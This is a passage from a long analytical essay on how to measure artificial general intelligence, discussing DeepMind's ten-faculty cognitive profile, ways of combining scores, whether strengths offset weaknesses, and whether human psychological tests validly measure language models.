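Burnell and colleagues disagree, calling AGI a "critical milestone". They think a system with every human cognitive capability would mark a historic moment and make many new applications possible. Both sides could be partly right, because an event can be historic without having sudden effects, like the first photograph, which most people alive at the time didn't notice.

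The argument is also a stronger objection to the word "AGI" in the paper's title than to the cognitive profile. A hospital might want to know that a system plans well but has a poor memory, even if no combination of scores had any special importance.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that one kind of ability might have sudden effects. If AI could do AI research by itself, it might improve much faster than companies and governments could adapt. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay mentions the danger of losing control of future systems that improve themselves. But this is a reason to measure skill at AI research, not all ten faculties. A system could probably design better AI while being very bad at reading tone of voice, so the danger might arise well before AGI, and the profile might not help anyone predict it.

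In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term makes people who want different things appear to agree, and that it hides choices about values behind what looks like a purely scientific aim. They would prefer researchers to pursue more specific goals, and a wider range of people to help choose them.

For example, one group of researchers might want AI that helps nurses, and another might want AI that replaces programmers. If both say they are working on AGI, they can share conferences and funding without discussing which goal would be better for people. Once a benchmark for AGI exists, companies will work on whatever raises their scores, so the benchmark's designers influence what gets built.

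DeepMind's proposal addresses the complaint about vagueness fairly well, because "better prospective memory" is a much more specific goal than "AGI". It addresses the complaint about values less well, because DeepMind lists the ability to deceive people as a capability worth recording without saying whether anybody should try to improve it. The contest let more people take part, but they could only write tests for faculties DeepMind had already chosen, so the Turkish engineer's knowledge of wastewater would have had no obvious place in it.

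### How general is human intelligence?

Deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and his co-authors argue that human intelligence is specialized, so it makes little sense to call a humanlike machine "general". Chollet agrees that human intelligence is specialized but still thinks human tasks are the right ones to test.

A lock with five switches, each up or down, illustrates the point. The switches have 32 possible settings, and each setting either opens the lock or doesn't, so there are 2^32, or about four billion, possible rules for when the lock opens. People could quickly learn a rule such as "it opens when the first switch is up" or "it opens when most of the switches are up". But nearly all of the four billion rules have no pattern, and we could learn one of those only by memorizing which settings open the lock. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and hardly anyone could memorize which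 of them work. We don't notice this limitation because we can learn most of the rules we meet in life.

This is a good argument against the claim that humans can learn anything, but DeepMind does not make that claim. Its chart compares systems with people on abilities that people have, and the comparison would work just as well if we called the result "humanlike breadth".

LeCun's point is stronger as advice about what to build. If evolution gave us a set of abilities because our ancestors needed them, an engineer has no special reason to copy the whole set. A system for designing drugs may not need to recognize faces. Burnell and colleagues could answer that many useful systems have to work among people, in offices and homes designed for people, where most human abilities help. That seems right for a general assistant, but it doesn't show that the most valuable AI will be one.

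### The claim that AGI is already here

Other critics think the search for a test comes too late. In *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues (2026) argued that current AI systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They weren't responding to DeepMind's ten faculties, which were published later, but the two papers contradict each other.

We call people intelligent even though nobody is good at everything. When we meet a stranger who can discuss history, fix a program and explain a joke, we soon conclude that they have general intelligence, without testing their memory for faces. Language models can do all of this and much more, so we need a reason to hold them to a higher standard.

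A patient with severe amnesia may talk, calculate and reason normally but forget everything new within minutes. Most of us would still say that this patient has general intelligence, although they have lost something important. DeepMind's insistence on every faculty seems too harsh here.

But we have good reason to demand more from a machine, because we can't take its basic abilities for granted as we can a person's. A conversation that would be convincing evidence of a stranger's abilities is therefore much weaker evidence of a machine's.

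The disagreement is partly about words. Chen and colleagues ask whether AI has the kind of intelligence that people have, which someone can have despite serious gaps. DeepMind asks whether AI has the full range of human abilities. Current systems might pass the first test and fail the second, in which case general intelligence would have arrived and Legg would still be right to wait. But we could not use the first test to decide whether a system is ready to replace a person, because the gaps might be in abilities the job requires.

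### One system or a society of them

A premise of all these arguments is that AGI would be a single system. A DeepMind Institute essay from September 2026 argues that AGI may instead arrive as a society of agents, in which many AI systems work together to do what none of them can do alone.

Human groups already work like this. In the Hacker News thread in March, a user called Cyph0n pointed out that no individual mind could have put people on the moon. Nobody at a large aircraft manufacturer knows how to build the whole airplane, either. If we tested the employees one at a time, we would badly underestimate what the company can do.

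A group of weak agents can be surprisingly strong. Suppose each of ten agents solves 30 percent of the problems in a test, and each has an independent chance on every problem. If the group can recognize a correct answer when one of its members finds it, it fails only when all ten do:

1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97

The group solves 97 percent of the problems, but this depends heavily on the agents failing at different things. If they all fail on the same 70 percent of the problems, the group solves 30 percent, the same as each member. Today's leading systems tend to share weaknesses, so a group of them would probably gain much less than this calculation suggests. The group would also need a reliable way to recognize correct answers, which is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check but hard for a bathroom design.

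DeepMind's protocol could still be useful here, because testers can give the same tasks to a group of agents as to one, and Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate a system as a whole even when it calls on other AI systems. Choosing a human baseline is harder. If a thousand agents outperform a single adult, that may be only because there are more of them. A team of people who could divide the work and correct each other's mistakes would be a fairer comparison, but the March protocol collects scores only from individuals.

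## One score, a profile or a minimum on every ability

Testers have to decide how to interpret a list of results, whether they examine one system or a thousand working together. Hendrycks and colleagues add the results into one score, while Burnell and colleagues report them as a profile with no total. A stricter option is to require a minimum on every ability, so that a system fails if it has a single weakness. Chollet avoids most of the problem by treating one ability, efficient learning, as decisive.

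The sum and the minimum give the same result at an AGI score of 100, because a system must earn every point to reach it. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues therefore sets a minimum on every ability. The choice between a sum and a minimum matters for systems that score lower, including both of those they tested.

Chollet's option is attractive because a quick learner can repair its other weaknesses, provided it already has certain other abilities. A system that negotiates badly today could be good at it next month, unless it forgets everything when the session ends. No amount of learning will let a system without a camera see. Chollet's formula also averages over many tasks, so very efficient learning in one area can offset poor learning in another, and he still has to decide how much of that to allow.

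### From an average to a minimum

The ordinary average and the minimum belong to one family of formulas, called the *generalized mean*. For *n* scores, from s₁ to sₙ, it is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number *p* determines how much a system's high score on one ability, such as 90, can make up for a low score on another, such as 10.

- At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average: (90 + 10) / 2 = 50.
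- As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together: √(90 × 10) = 30.
- At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean: 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18.
- When p is very negative, the result is close to the lowest score, 10.

If both scores were 50, every version would give 50. The lower figures come entirely from the unevenness.

GPT-5's ten published results, as percentages of the points available, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The zero is for long-term memory storage. The right-hand column shows what would change if GPT-5 had earned one of the ten points in that domain.

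| Way of combining the ten results | GPT-5 as published | With one point for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 57 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 49 | 54 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 49 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 37 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 10 |

GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scored zero on one ability, and its full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing cannot raise it. One point on that ability would bring the mean to 49. Whether GPT-5 earned that point may depend on whether ChatGPT's saved notes count as an external tool, and that decision should not move the score from 0 to 49.

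### The coherence-based measure

In October 2025, soon after the AGI score appeared, a researcher at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, proposed a compromise. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the ordinary average lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. But he also finds the strictest formulas too harsh, because they reduce a lot of real progress to almost nothing. So he calculates the generalized mean for every p from −1 to 1, draws the results as a curve, and takes the curve's average height:

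coherence score = ½ × (area under M(p) between p = −1 and p = 1)

Fourati scores GPT-5 at 24 percent and GPT-4 at 7 percent. The GPT-5 result is based on the model's original AGI score of 58, and the corrected score of 57 gives about 23 percent.

A zero would still reduce the whole left half of the curve to zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. His published figures match a floor of one millionth of full marks. Because of this floor, he reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, when the true value is 0. He describes the floor as the smallest ability a test could detect, but Hendrycks and colleagues score memory storage in whole points out of ten. Their zero means that GPT-5 earned less than one point, which is very weak evidence that its ability is a millionth of a person's.

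GPT-5's coherence score depends heavily on the choice of floor. With a floor of 1 percent instead of a millionth, the score would be about 36. If GPT-5 had earned one point for memory storage, it would be about 48, twice the published figure. Fourati also imagines a successor with three points for memory storage and no other improvement, and sees its much higher score as a sign that small improvements to the weakest ability bring large gains. That successor would score about 54, but most of its gain over GPT-5 would come from the first point, when the score stops depending on the floor.

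Fourati applies the same reasoning inside each domain. GPT-5's score for auditory processing then falls from 60 percent to about 1 percent, because the model scored zero on phonetics, rhythm and musical judgment. He takes such results as evidence that even 24 percent is optimistic. But a person who follows every conversation perfectly and can't keep a beat would also score close to zero for hearing, which seems absurd. A formula that doesn't let strengths offset weaknesses is sensible only if it treats the right abilities as essential.

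As further support, Fourati points out that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 percent. This was never strong evidence, since two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing. A system could solve every puzzle and still score zero for memory storage. The evidence looks weaker now that Yi-Chia Chen's contest entry has solved 91 percent of the private puzzles.

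Fourati's measure also gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 67 percent, but on 17 ordinary benchmarks. That score is not comparable with GPT-5's 24 percent, because none of those benchmarks measures lasting memory. Fourati warns that such a figure describes only the abilities tested.

### Does strength make up for weakness?

All of this rests on the premise that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. In people, whether it can depends on the job. A forgetful nurse can do excellent work with a checklist, but a radiologist can't make up for poor eyesight with a good memory.

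AI systems also have workarounds. A model that can't store memories can reread a client's whole correspondence before each reply, and one that misremembers facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and consider them brittle. They think rereading takes a lot of computation and fails once a job needs weeks of accumulated experience. They may well be right about long jobs, but the workaround may be all the client needs for a job that takes an afternoon.

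The most direct test of the premise is in *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated 17 models from 2024 on questions that required one skill, such as reasoning or interpreting images, and questions that required two at once. In 58 cases, a model was clearly better at one of the two skills than at the other. Its score on the combined questions was below both single-skill scores in 38 of these cases. In the other 20, it was between the two but closer to the weaker one.

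If compensation were common, many combined scores should have been close to the score for the stronger skill, and none were. But a weakest link can't fully explain the 38 cases, because a system limited only by its weaker skill should score about the same as on that skill alone, not lower. The combined questions may have been harder. Zhong and colleagues used the same mix of easy, medium and hard questions throughout, but people judged the difficulty, and models may find different questions hard.

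They also tried changing each skill with instructions tailored to it. Instructions about images raised the image score of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning score by 1.4. Images were its weaker skill, and its combined score, on questions that needed both skills, rose by 4.6. Instructions about reasoning raised the reasoning score by 2.9 points, but the image score fell by 1.0 and the combined score by 3.5. In nine of the ten cases where one skill improved and the other declined, the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker skill. This is better evidence than the comparison of separate questions, though a 1.0-point fall in images seems too small to cause a 3.5-point fall in the combined score. With only 100 questions per skill, some of these changes are probably noise.

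A newer study tests the premise with item response theory. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared two models of how a pair of planning abilities might combine. In the compensatory model, the abilities a₁ and a₂ add up before the test taker meets a question of difficulty d:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁ + a₂ − d)))

In the non-compensatory model, each ability has its own chance of success, and the two chances multiply:

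chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁ − d₁))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₂ − d₂)))

If a system has abilities of 3 and −1 and a question's difficulties are all zero, the compensatory model gives the system an 88 percent chance of answering correctly. The non-compensatory model multiplies the separate chances for the two abilities, 95 percent and 27 percent, which gives about 26 percent.

On 1,040 planning questions, the non-compensatory model with two abilities correctly predicted 86.1 percent of the answers the researchers had held back, compared with 84.7 percent for the compensatory one. It also did better on measures that account for the number of adjustable quantities. Huang and colleagues conclude that strength in one planning ability can't fully offset weakness in the other.

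The comparison by Huang and colleagues supports this conclusion less well than it seems to. In their compensatory model, every question draws equally on both abilities, so only the sum a₁ + a₂ matters. A model with one ability equal to that sum would make exactly the same predictions, so they were bound to find that the compensatory model did hardly better than a one-ability model. They have good evidence that planning involves more than one ability, but a fair test of compensation would let some questions depend mostly on one ability and some mostly on the other.

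In their experiments, larger models were better at predicting what a single action would do, but no better at working out which situations were reachable at all. The models almost always failed one type of question. When the researchers supplied the missing ability by giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable situations, its accuracy on reachability questions rose from 57 to 70 percent.

But the same study contains a clear case of compensation. The researchers asked the model to write a program that would list the situations. The program listed them correctly for only 325 of the 1,040 questions, but the model then answered all 325 correctly. A model that programs better would get correct lists more often, and today's leading models program far better than the open models in the study, none of which had more than 27 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra wrote itself a program to get through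 one of the ARC-AGI-3 mazes.

So weaknesses usually hold AI systems back, but strength elsewhere can sometimes make up for them. No single value of p can describe both situations. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to vary two abilities separately on the same real jobs. Suppose a system completes 80 percent of the jobs with both abilities intact and 20 percent with both impaired. Impairing either one alone should leave it at around 50 percent if strength fully compensates for weakness, or about 20 percent if each ability is a bottleneck. Nobody appears to have done this for DeepMind's ten faculties, though testers could start by taking away a system's notes, then adding distractions instead, then doing both.

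### Above the median on everything

Burnell and colleagues avoid choosing a formula, but their example profiles in effect set a minimum on every faculty, because a score below the human median on even one counts as a significant weakness. They describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching "the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". Few humans have this profile, though it is natural to call it human-level.

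How few depends on how strongly the faculties correlate. Burnell and colleagues don't give a figure for this, so the table covers the whole range, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties is equally correlated.

| Correlation between any two faculties | Share of people above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percent |
| 0.3 | 4 percent |
| 0.5 | 9 percent |
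| 0.8 | 23 percent |
| 1 | 50 percent |

Most people fail at any correlation below 1. They have to, since half of them are already below the median on the first faculty.

The phrase "at least 50% of the human sample" is accurate for each faculty separately but misleading about people overall, because the system beats a different half of the sample on each one. Suppose a system scores exactly at the median on all ten faculties, as very few people would, and people's scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5. The system would beat about one person in 11 on every faculty and lose to about one in 11 on every faculty. The other nine in 11 would be better than the system on some faculties and worse on others.

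A minimum that half of all adults could meet would have to be much lower, because at a correlation of 0.5 between faculties, the typical person's weakest faculty is at about the 14th percentile. If a system were at the 20th percentile on planning and above the median on everything else, its lowest score would be higher than most people's, yet its profile would count as significantly weak. Only about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, so DeepMind's third example profile describes a system far beyond human-level in any ordinary sense.

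There is a good argument for asking more of a machine, however. People cover for each other's weaknesses, so an office with one forgetful employee can give the filing to somebody else. If a company replaces the whole office with copies of one system, every copy has the same weakness. We then need to compare the system with the whole office, and the median on every faculty may even be too low a standard.

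A percentile also doesn't show whether an ability is good enough. Half of all adults are below the median at recognizing faces, yet most of them still recognize their friends. If the minimum is meant to guarantee that a system can cope, testers should set it at the level where people start to have trouble, which will differ by ability. Until researchers know those levels, the median is a convenient but arbitrary minimum.

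### Headlines, diagnosis and rules

A total is useful for news reports and for seeing roughly how fast AI is improving. "From 27 to 57 percent in two years" is easy to remember, and few readers would study twenty separate results. But *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that putting two scores on the same scale doesn't make a five-point gain worth the same on both. A rise in the total from 57 to 62 could mean a little more general knowledge or the beginnings of a lasting memory.

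The choice of formula matters more as AI abilities become less correlated. If all of a system's abilities rose together, every formula would give about the same result. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis in which one common factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, but only 64 percent after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Four benchmarks are too few to confirm a trend, but if it is real, a total score now leaves out more of the differences between abilities than it used to.

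A profile is clearly better for diagnosis. A developer can't tell what to fix from a score of 57, but knows where to start if the profile shows a zero for memory storage. However, two people can look at the same profile and disagree about whether the system is an AGI. That hardly matters to the developer, but it makes a profile useless as a trigger for a law or a contract unless somebody adds a threshold.

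A rule for deciding whether a system may do a job should usually set a minimum on each ability the job requires, and only on those. Reynolds gives the example of legal research, where a lawyer may reject work over a citation that nobody can trace. A high score in mathematics doesn't make up for that. Legal research doesn't require musical ability, so the rule should set no minimum for it.

A safety law that took effect only when a system reached a minimum on every ability would not apply to a highly capable system with no sense of rhythm, and a company could leave that weakness in place on purpose. A law based on a total score would be harder to evade this way, but it could still miss a system that is dangerous at one thing and poor at the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can create a virus capable of causing a pandemic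 and one that can carry out cyberattacks on power grids. Lawmakers worried about such systems should name the dangerous ability and test for it directly.

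## Whether tests made for people measure the same thing in machines

A minimum score for memory makes sense only if the test measures memory. Doctors can learn a lot about an older patient's overall strength from a grip test, because people with a strong grip usually have strong legs too. A bench vise would outscore any patient on the same test, and the test would measure its grip correctly, but the score couldn't be used to predict anything else about the vise.

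Psychologists use mental tests to infer abilities that the tests don't measure directly. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits can probably also follow complicated instructions, because human abilities correlate in ways that psychologists have studied for over a century. A machine could pass the same test and have none of the other abilities that usually go with passing in people.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published data from people. When asked to repeat nine digits, the models were right 75 percent of the time and people 33 percent. When asked to repeat three digits backward, the models were right 61 percent of the time and people 96 percent. We would assume that a person who can repeat nine digits can also reverse three. The digits also stayed visible to the models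 throughout, so the test may not have measured their memory at all.

Hou and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, and the mismatch was less than half as large among the nine biggest. It may well be even smaller in a system like GPT-6.2 Astra. But a tester who relied on what is normal in people would have missed it in every model tested.

### Measurement invariance

A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if it relates to the ability in the same way in both. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formal condition:

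F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the score, w is the ability and v is the group. Once we know a test taker's ability, learning which group they belong to should not change the scores we expect.

Suppose a puzzle test works like this in people and machines:

- People: score = 20 + 10 × ability
- Machines: score = 50 + 4 × ability

Machines might start higher because their training text contained similar puzzles. A score of 60 then means an ability of 4 in a person but only 2.5 in a machine, while a score of 90 means 7 in a person and 10 in a machine. If we used the human formula for machines, we would overrate the one that scored 60 and underrate the one that scored 90.

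In a weaker form of invariance, an extra unit of ability adds the same number of points in both groups, but the starting points differ. If the machine formula were 50 + 10 × ability, a ten-point gap between two machines would reflect the same difference in ability as a ten-point gap between two people. We still couldn't compare a machine with a person, because a score of 60 would mean an ability of 1 in the machine and 4 in the person. DeepMind's percentiles place a machine's score among people's scores, so they need the strong form.

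*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that nobody should interpret a machine's score as they would a person's without first checking for invariance. The clearest failures so far come from personality tests. The 2023 paper found that the questions related to the underlying traits quite differently in language models and in people. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, reached a similar conclusion after giving 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk. Agreeing with every statement can look like a personality on a questionnaire but won't solve a geometry problem, so these results don't settle the matter for ability tests, which have right answers.

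Habits can still spoil some ability tests, including tests of metacognition. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, the model judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden rule and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B was right 87 percent of the time and always bet low. In a second run, the researchers labeled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, and 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time. For those models, the bets mostly measured a preference for a letter. Turn Bench's designer had considered bets as a better test than asking models how confident they are, but anyone who uses bets would have to rule out such habits.

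The researchers also asked people and models directly how confident they were in their answers. They then took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and worked out how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50 percent. People reached 71 percent and models 57 percent. But a language model also assigns a probability to each possible answer before it writes one. When the researchers used those probabilities instead, the figure rose to 76 percent for the 41 models whose probabilities they could read on enough questions. So many of the same models are either worse than people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones or slightly better, depending on which measure the tester uses. DeepMind would have to choose a measure before it could place a system on the metacognition scale.

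### Which abilities show up in AI test scores?

Researchers can also give many models many tests and use factor analysis to see whether the scores group the same way people's do. Ryan Burnell, lead author of DeepMind's 2026 framework, tried this before he joined the company. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82 percent of the variation. The researchers interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning, and skill at predicting the next word of a text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting words.

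This study is now mainly of historical interest. Many of its models were versions of GPT-3, and 29 models are very few for 27 tasks. The three factors also fit the data poorly, as the researchers acknowledged. Even the reasoning factor was a strange mixture, because a test of recognizing toxic comments belonged to it strongly and two tests of deduction only weakly.

Larger studies have mostly found one dominant factor. These include a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and the newest, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Zhu also describes an exception, a study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors.

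| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | a general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, March 2026 | 156 | 10 | one factor, with 75 percent of the variation |
| Maimon and colleagues, 2026 | 60 | 44 | eight factors |
| Hou and colleagues, July 2026 | 54 | 13 | two dimensions, the second one unstable |
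| Zhu, August 2026 | 96, counting each reasoning setting separately | 12 | one factor |

The number of factors depends partly on the analyst's rule for which ones to keep. Zhu kept a factor only if it was stronger than random data would usually produce, while Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule.

None of these studies recovers the broad abilities of CHC theory or DeepMind's ten faculties. This is weaker evidence against the two lists than it seems, because most of the studies used ordinary AI benchmarks, which concentrate on knowledge, reasoning and coding. An analysis can't find a factor for hearing if none of the tests involves sound. It also can't find an ability that every model lacks, because if all the models score zero for long-term memory storage, for example, those scores don't vary and so can't correlate with any others.

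Hou and colleagues came closest to a direct test. Their 13 tasks fall into five groups (working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition), all of which DeepMind's list covers in some form. If these groups are real in machines, a model's score on one task should help predict its score on another in the same group, beyond what its general ability predicts. Knowing the groups reduced the prediction error by only 3 percent, which could easily be chance, and about 15 percent of random groupings did at least as well. When the researchers simulated data with groups as strong as those in one large human sample, the real groups beat at least 95 percent of random groupings in nearly every simulation.

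The individual correlations are just as odd. In people, scores on the digit task have a correlation of 0.32 with scores on another working memory task, which involves noticing when a letter repeats one from two or three places back. In models, the correlation is 0.08. The models' digit scores correlate more strongly with their scores on naming a color while ignoring a distracting word, at 0.44, compared with 0.06 in people.

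However, the overall difference in grouping between people and models was not statistically clear. A correlation of 0.32 also means that one task accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in the other, so a single memory test is a rough guide even to a person's memory. This supports DeepMind's rule that testers should use several different tasks for each faculty.

### Is there a general intelligence factor in machines?

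The dominant factor in models' test scores may reflect differences in their size and age rather than a machine version of *g*, the general intelligence factor in people. Similarly, in a group of children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones would tend to know more words, because children grow and learn at the same time. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor in an older set of results was probably a stand-in for model size.

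Zhu checked whether the main factor reflected the models' age. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the factor. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share of what the tests have in common fell from 74.5 percent to about 60 percent. Before the analysis, Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, and recorded the actual fall of 14.9 as a failed prediction. General progress over time therefore explains part of the factor, but far from all. Some of the rest may reflect differences in size or training budget between models of the same age.

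The same problem affects claims about narrower abilities. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creative work and found a single creativity factor that explained 81.5 percent of the variation. The factor still explained 76.8 percent after the researchers removed the effect of skill at letter puzzles. A separate creativity factor would interest DeepMind, which left creativity off its list as too hard to isolate. But this one may be mostly the general factor, because skill at one kind of puzzle can't capture everything that makes a newer or larger model better.

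A general factor also doesn't mean that models are equally good at everything. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on memory and 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics, and the typical person scores 50 on both. The models' memory and mathematics scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet all three are worse than the typical person at memory and better at mathematics. A factor analysis would miss this unevenness, which a cognitive profile would show.

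### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used summary of AI progress from Epoch AI, gives each model a single number. It works like item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on it rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the published scores together. The models don't all need to take the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap.

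Suppose s is 1 for three benchmarks. Model A scores 73 percent on the first and 50 percent on the second, so the second is one unit harder. Model B wasn't tested on the first but scores 73 percent on the second, which puts it one unit above A. If B scores 50 percent on the third, we can predict that A would score about 27 percent on it without testing A. Zhu notes that Ho and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. It is very useful for tracking progress over several years, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones replace them.

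The index's formula assumes a single general ability, so the index is not evidence that one exists. It would give every model one number even if the benchmarks had nothing in common, though its predictions would then be bad. They are usually good because benchmark scores correlate strongly, with an average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data. Zhu also tried to predict a model's score on each of four benchmarks of economically useful work from its other scores. Using three factors instead of one reduced the average squared error by an amount equal to about 4 percent of the variation in scores, but the single factor did better under some other prediction methods. On benchmarks like these, then, one number loses only a little information.

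A model that ranks high on the index can rank much lower on a different kind of test. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were the top two models on the index in November, but on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, Astra came first of 18 and Fable came ninth. The index also has no human scale, so a higher score shows that a model has improved but not how close it is to a person.

### Easy questions and the average person

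Humanity's First Exam is the best recent evidence on how people and machines differ as test takers. It is separate from DeepMind's framework, although some of the same people worked on both. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of its questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86 percent on the stricter measure, which requires four correct answers to each of four related questions.

People did worse than the best models did on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also gave questions to people, who worked without calculators or Internet access and were right 90.8 percent of the time. The selection of questions even favored people, because the researchers dropped questions that too many people got wrong and kept only those that some earlier model had failed.

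Nobody measured how consistent people are. A person with an independent 90.8 percent chance of getting each answer right would get sixteen right in a row only 21 percent of the time. The true figure is surely higher, because someone who has understood a question will usually get it right again, but it could easily be below 86 percent. The drop from 97 to 86 percent therefore shows that the best models are less dependable than their usual scores suggest, but not that they are less dependable than people.

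People and models also differed in which areas they found hard, which the averages don't show. On the researchers' original pool of questions, people scored lowest on mathematics and following procedures, at 76 percent, and highest on vision, at 84 percent. On the final questions, the models scored 98 percent on mathematics and following procedures and 83 percent on vision. Because the sets of questions differ, we can compare only the order of these figures, which is clearly reversed. Across 19 smaller categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and counting objects was easy for people but not for models.

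More time to reason helped the models much more with mathematics and procedures than with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned only briefly, its result on the strict measure fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent in mathematics and procedures but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent in vision. Giving a model more time to reason would therefore do little to improve its vision results.

A system can match an average person's score and still make very different mistakes. An office checks its employees' sums but not whether they counted the chairs right. If it replaced them with a system that had the same average score, it would be checking the wrong things. DeepMind's separate faculties would help, because counting objects comes under perception and deduction under reasoning. But perception also includes recognizing speech and understanding text, and good scores on those could still hide bad counting.

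### Rating the questions instead

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI without relying on how abilities correlate in people. José Hernández-Orallo worked on both this paper and the 2023 factor analysis. The paper's system, ADeLe, rates how much a question demands of any test taker on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the social sciences. Prunty and colleagues later adopted this method. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed written guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

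A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions whose demands on other scales are no higher. One small DeepSeek model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from a set of school arithmetic problems demands level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, so we should expect the model to succeed, and it gets 90.5 percent of the set right. On a set of olympiad problems that demand level 4 or 5, it gets 13.3 percent. Both sets are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, so a tester could conclude that the model can or can't reason depending on which set they used.

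The researchers then tried to predict whether each of 15 models would answer a particular question correctly. They again tested the predictions on pairs, this time one question the model got right and one it got wrong. Predictions from the ratings gave the correctly answered question better odds 84 percent of the time for familiar kinds of questions, 81 percent for new tasks and 75 percent for entirely new benchmarks. A language model that the researchers trained to predict success from the question's text did equally well on familiar kinds, slightly worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks. A model's average score can't separate the two questions, because it gives both the same odds.

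Another advantage of the ratings over factor analysis is that a model's profile doesn't change when other models join the study. The ratings are also useful for checking whether a test measures what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues found no benchmark that measured everything it was supposed to and nothing else. One on medical calculation depended mainly on the ability to find the relevant details in a patient's notes. DeepMind wants every task to target a specific ability, and few existing benchmarks would meet that requirement.

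In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that 6 of the 18 scales predicted success nearly as well as the full set, so good predictions don't prove that the 18 are the right ones. There they also called working memory and processing speed "not very insightful for AI systems", which conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to give those two abilities a fifth of the AGI score.

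The problem of invariance also remains. ADeLe's guidelines describe what people find demanding, but Humanity's First Exam is full of questions that people find trivial and models get wrong. This mismatch seems to be smaller for text, which is all ADeLe covers, and the models it tested did fail more often on questions with higher ratings. A question about a picture might have a low rating and still be hard for a machine. Because the researchers didn't give the questions to a sample of people, the profiles can't show where a model falls in the human range.

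### DeepMind's answer

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind already accept part of the objection. They call their list a "starting point" and warn that a test may fail to isolate the faculty it is meant to measure. They also take no position on how a system produces its results, so on their account a system that remembers accurately has a good memory, whatever mechanism it uses.

Testing what a machine can do, regardless of how it works, is a good reply to the complaint that machines don't remember the way people do, because a machine can have an ability without producing it the way people do. But this doesn't settle the question of invariance, which is whether success on the test goes with success on tasks outside it. Researchers have a century of evidence about which abilities go together in people. A tester who ignores how a machine works can't assume that evidence applies to machines, and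 has to collect new evidence about them.

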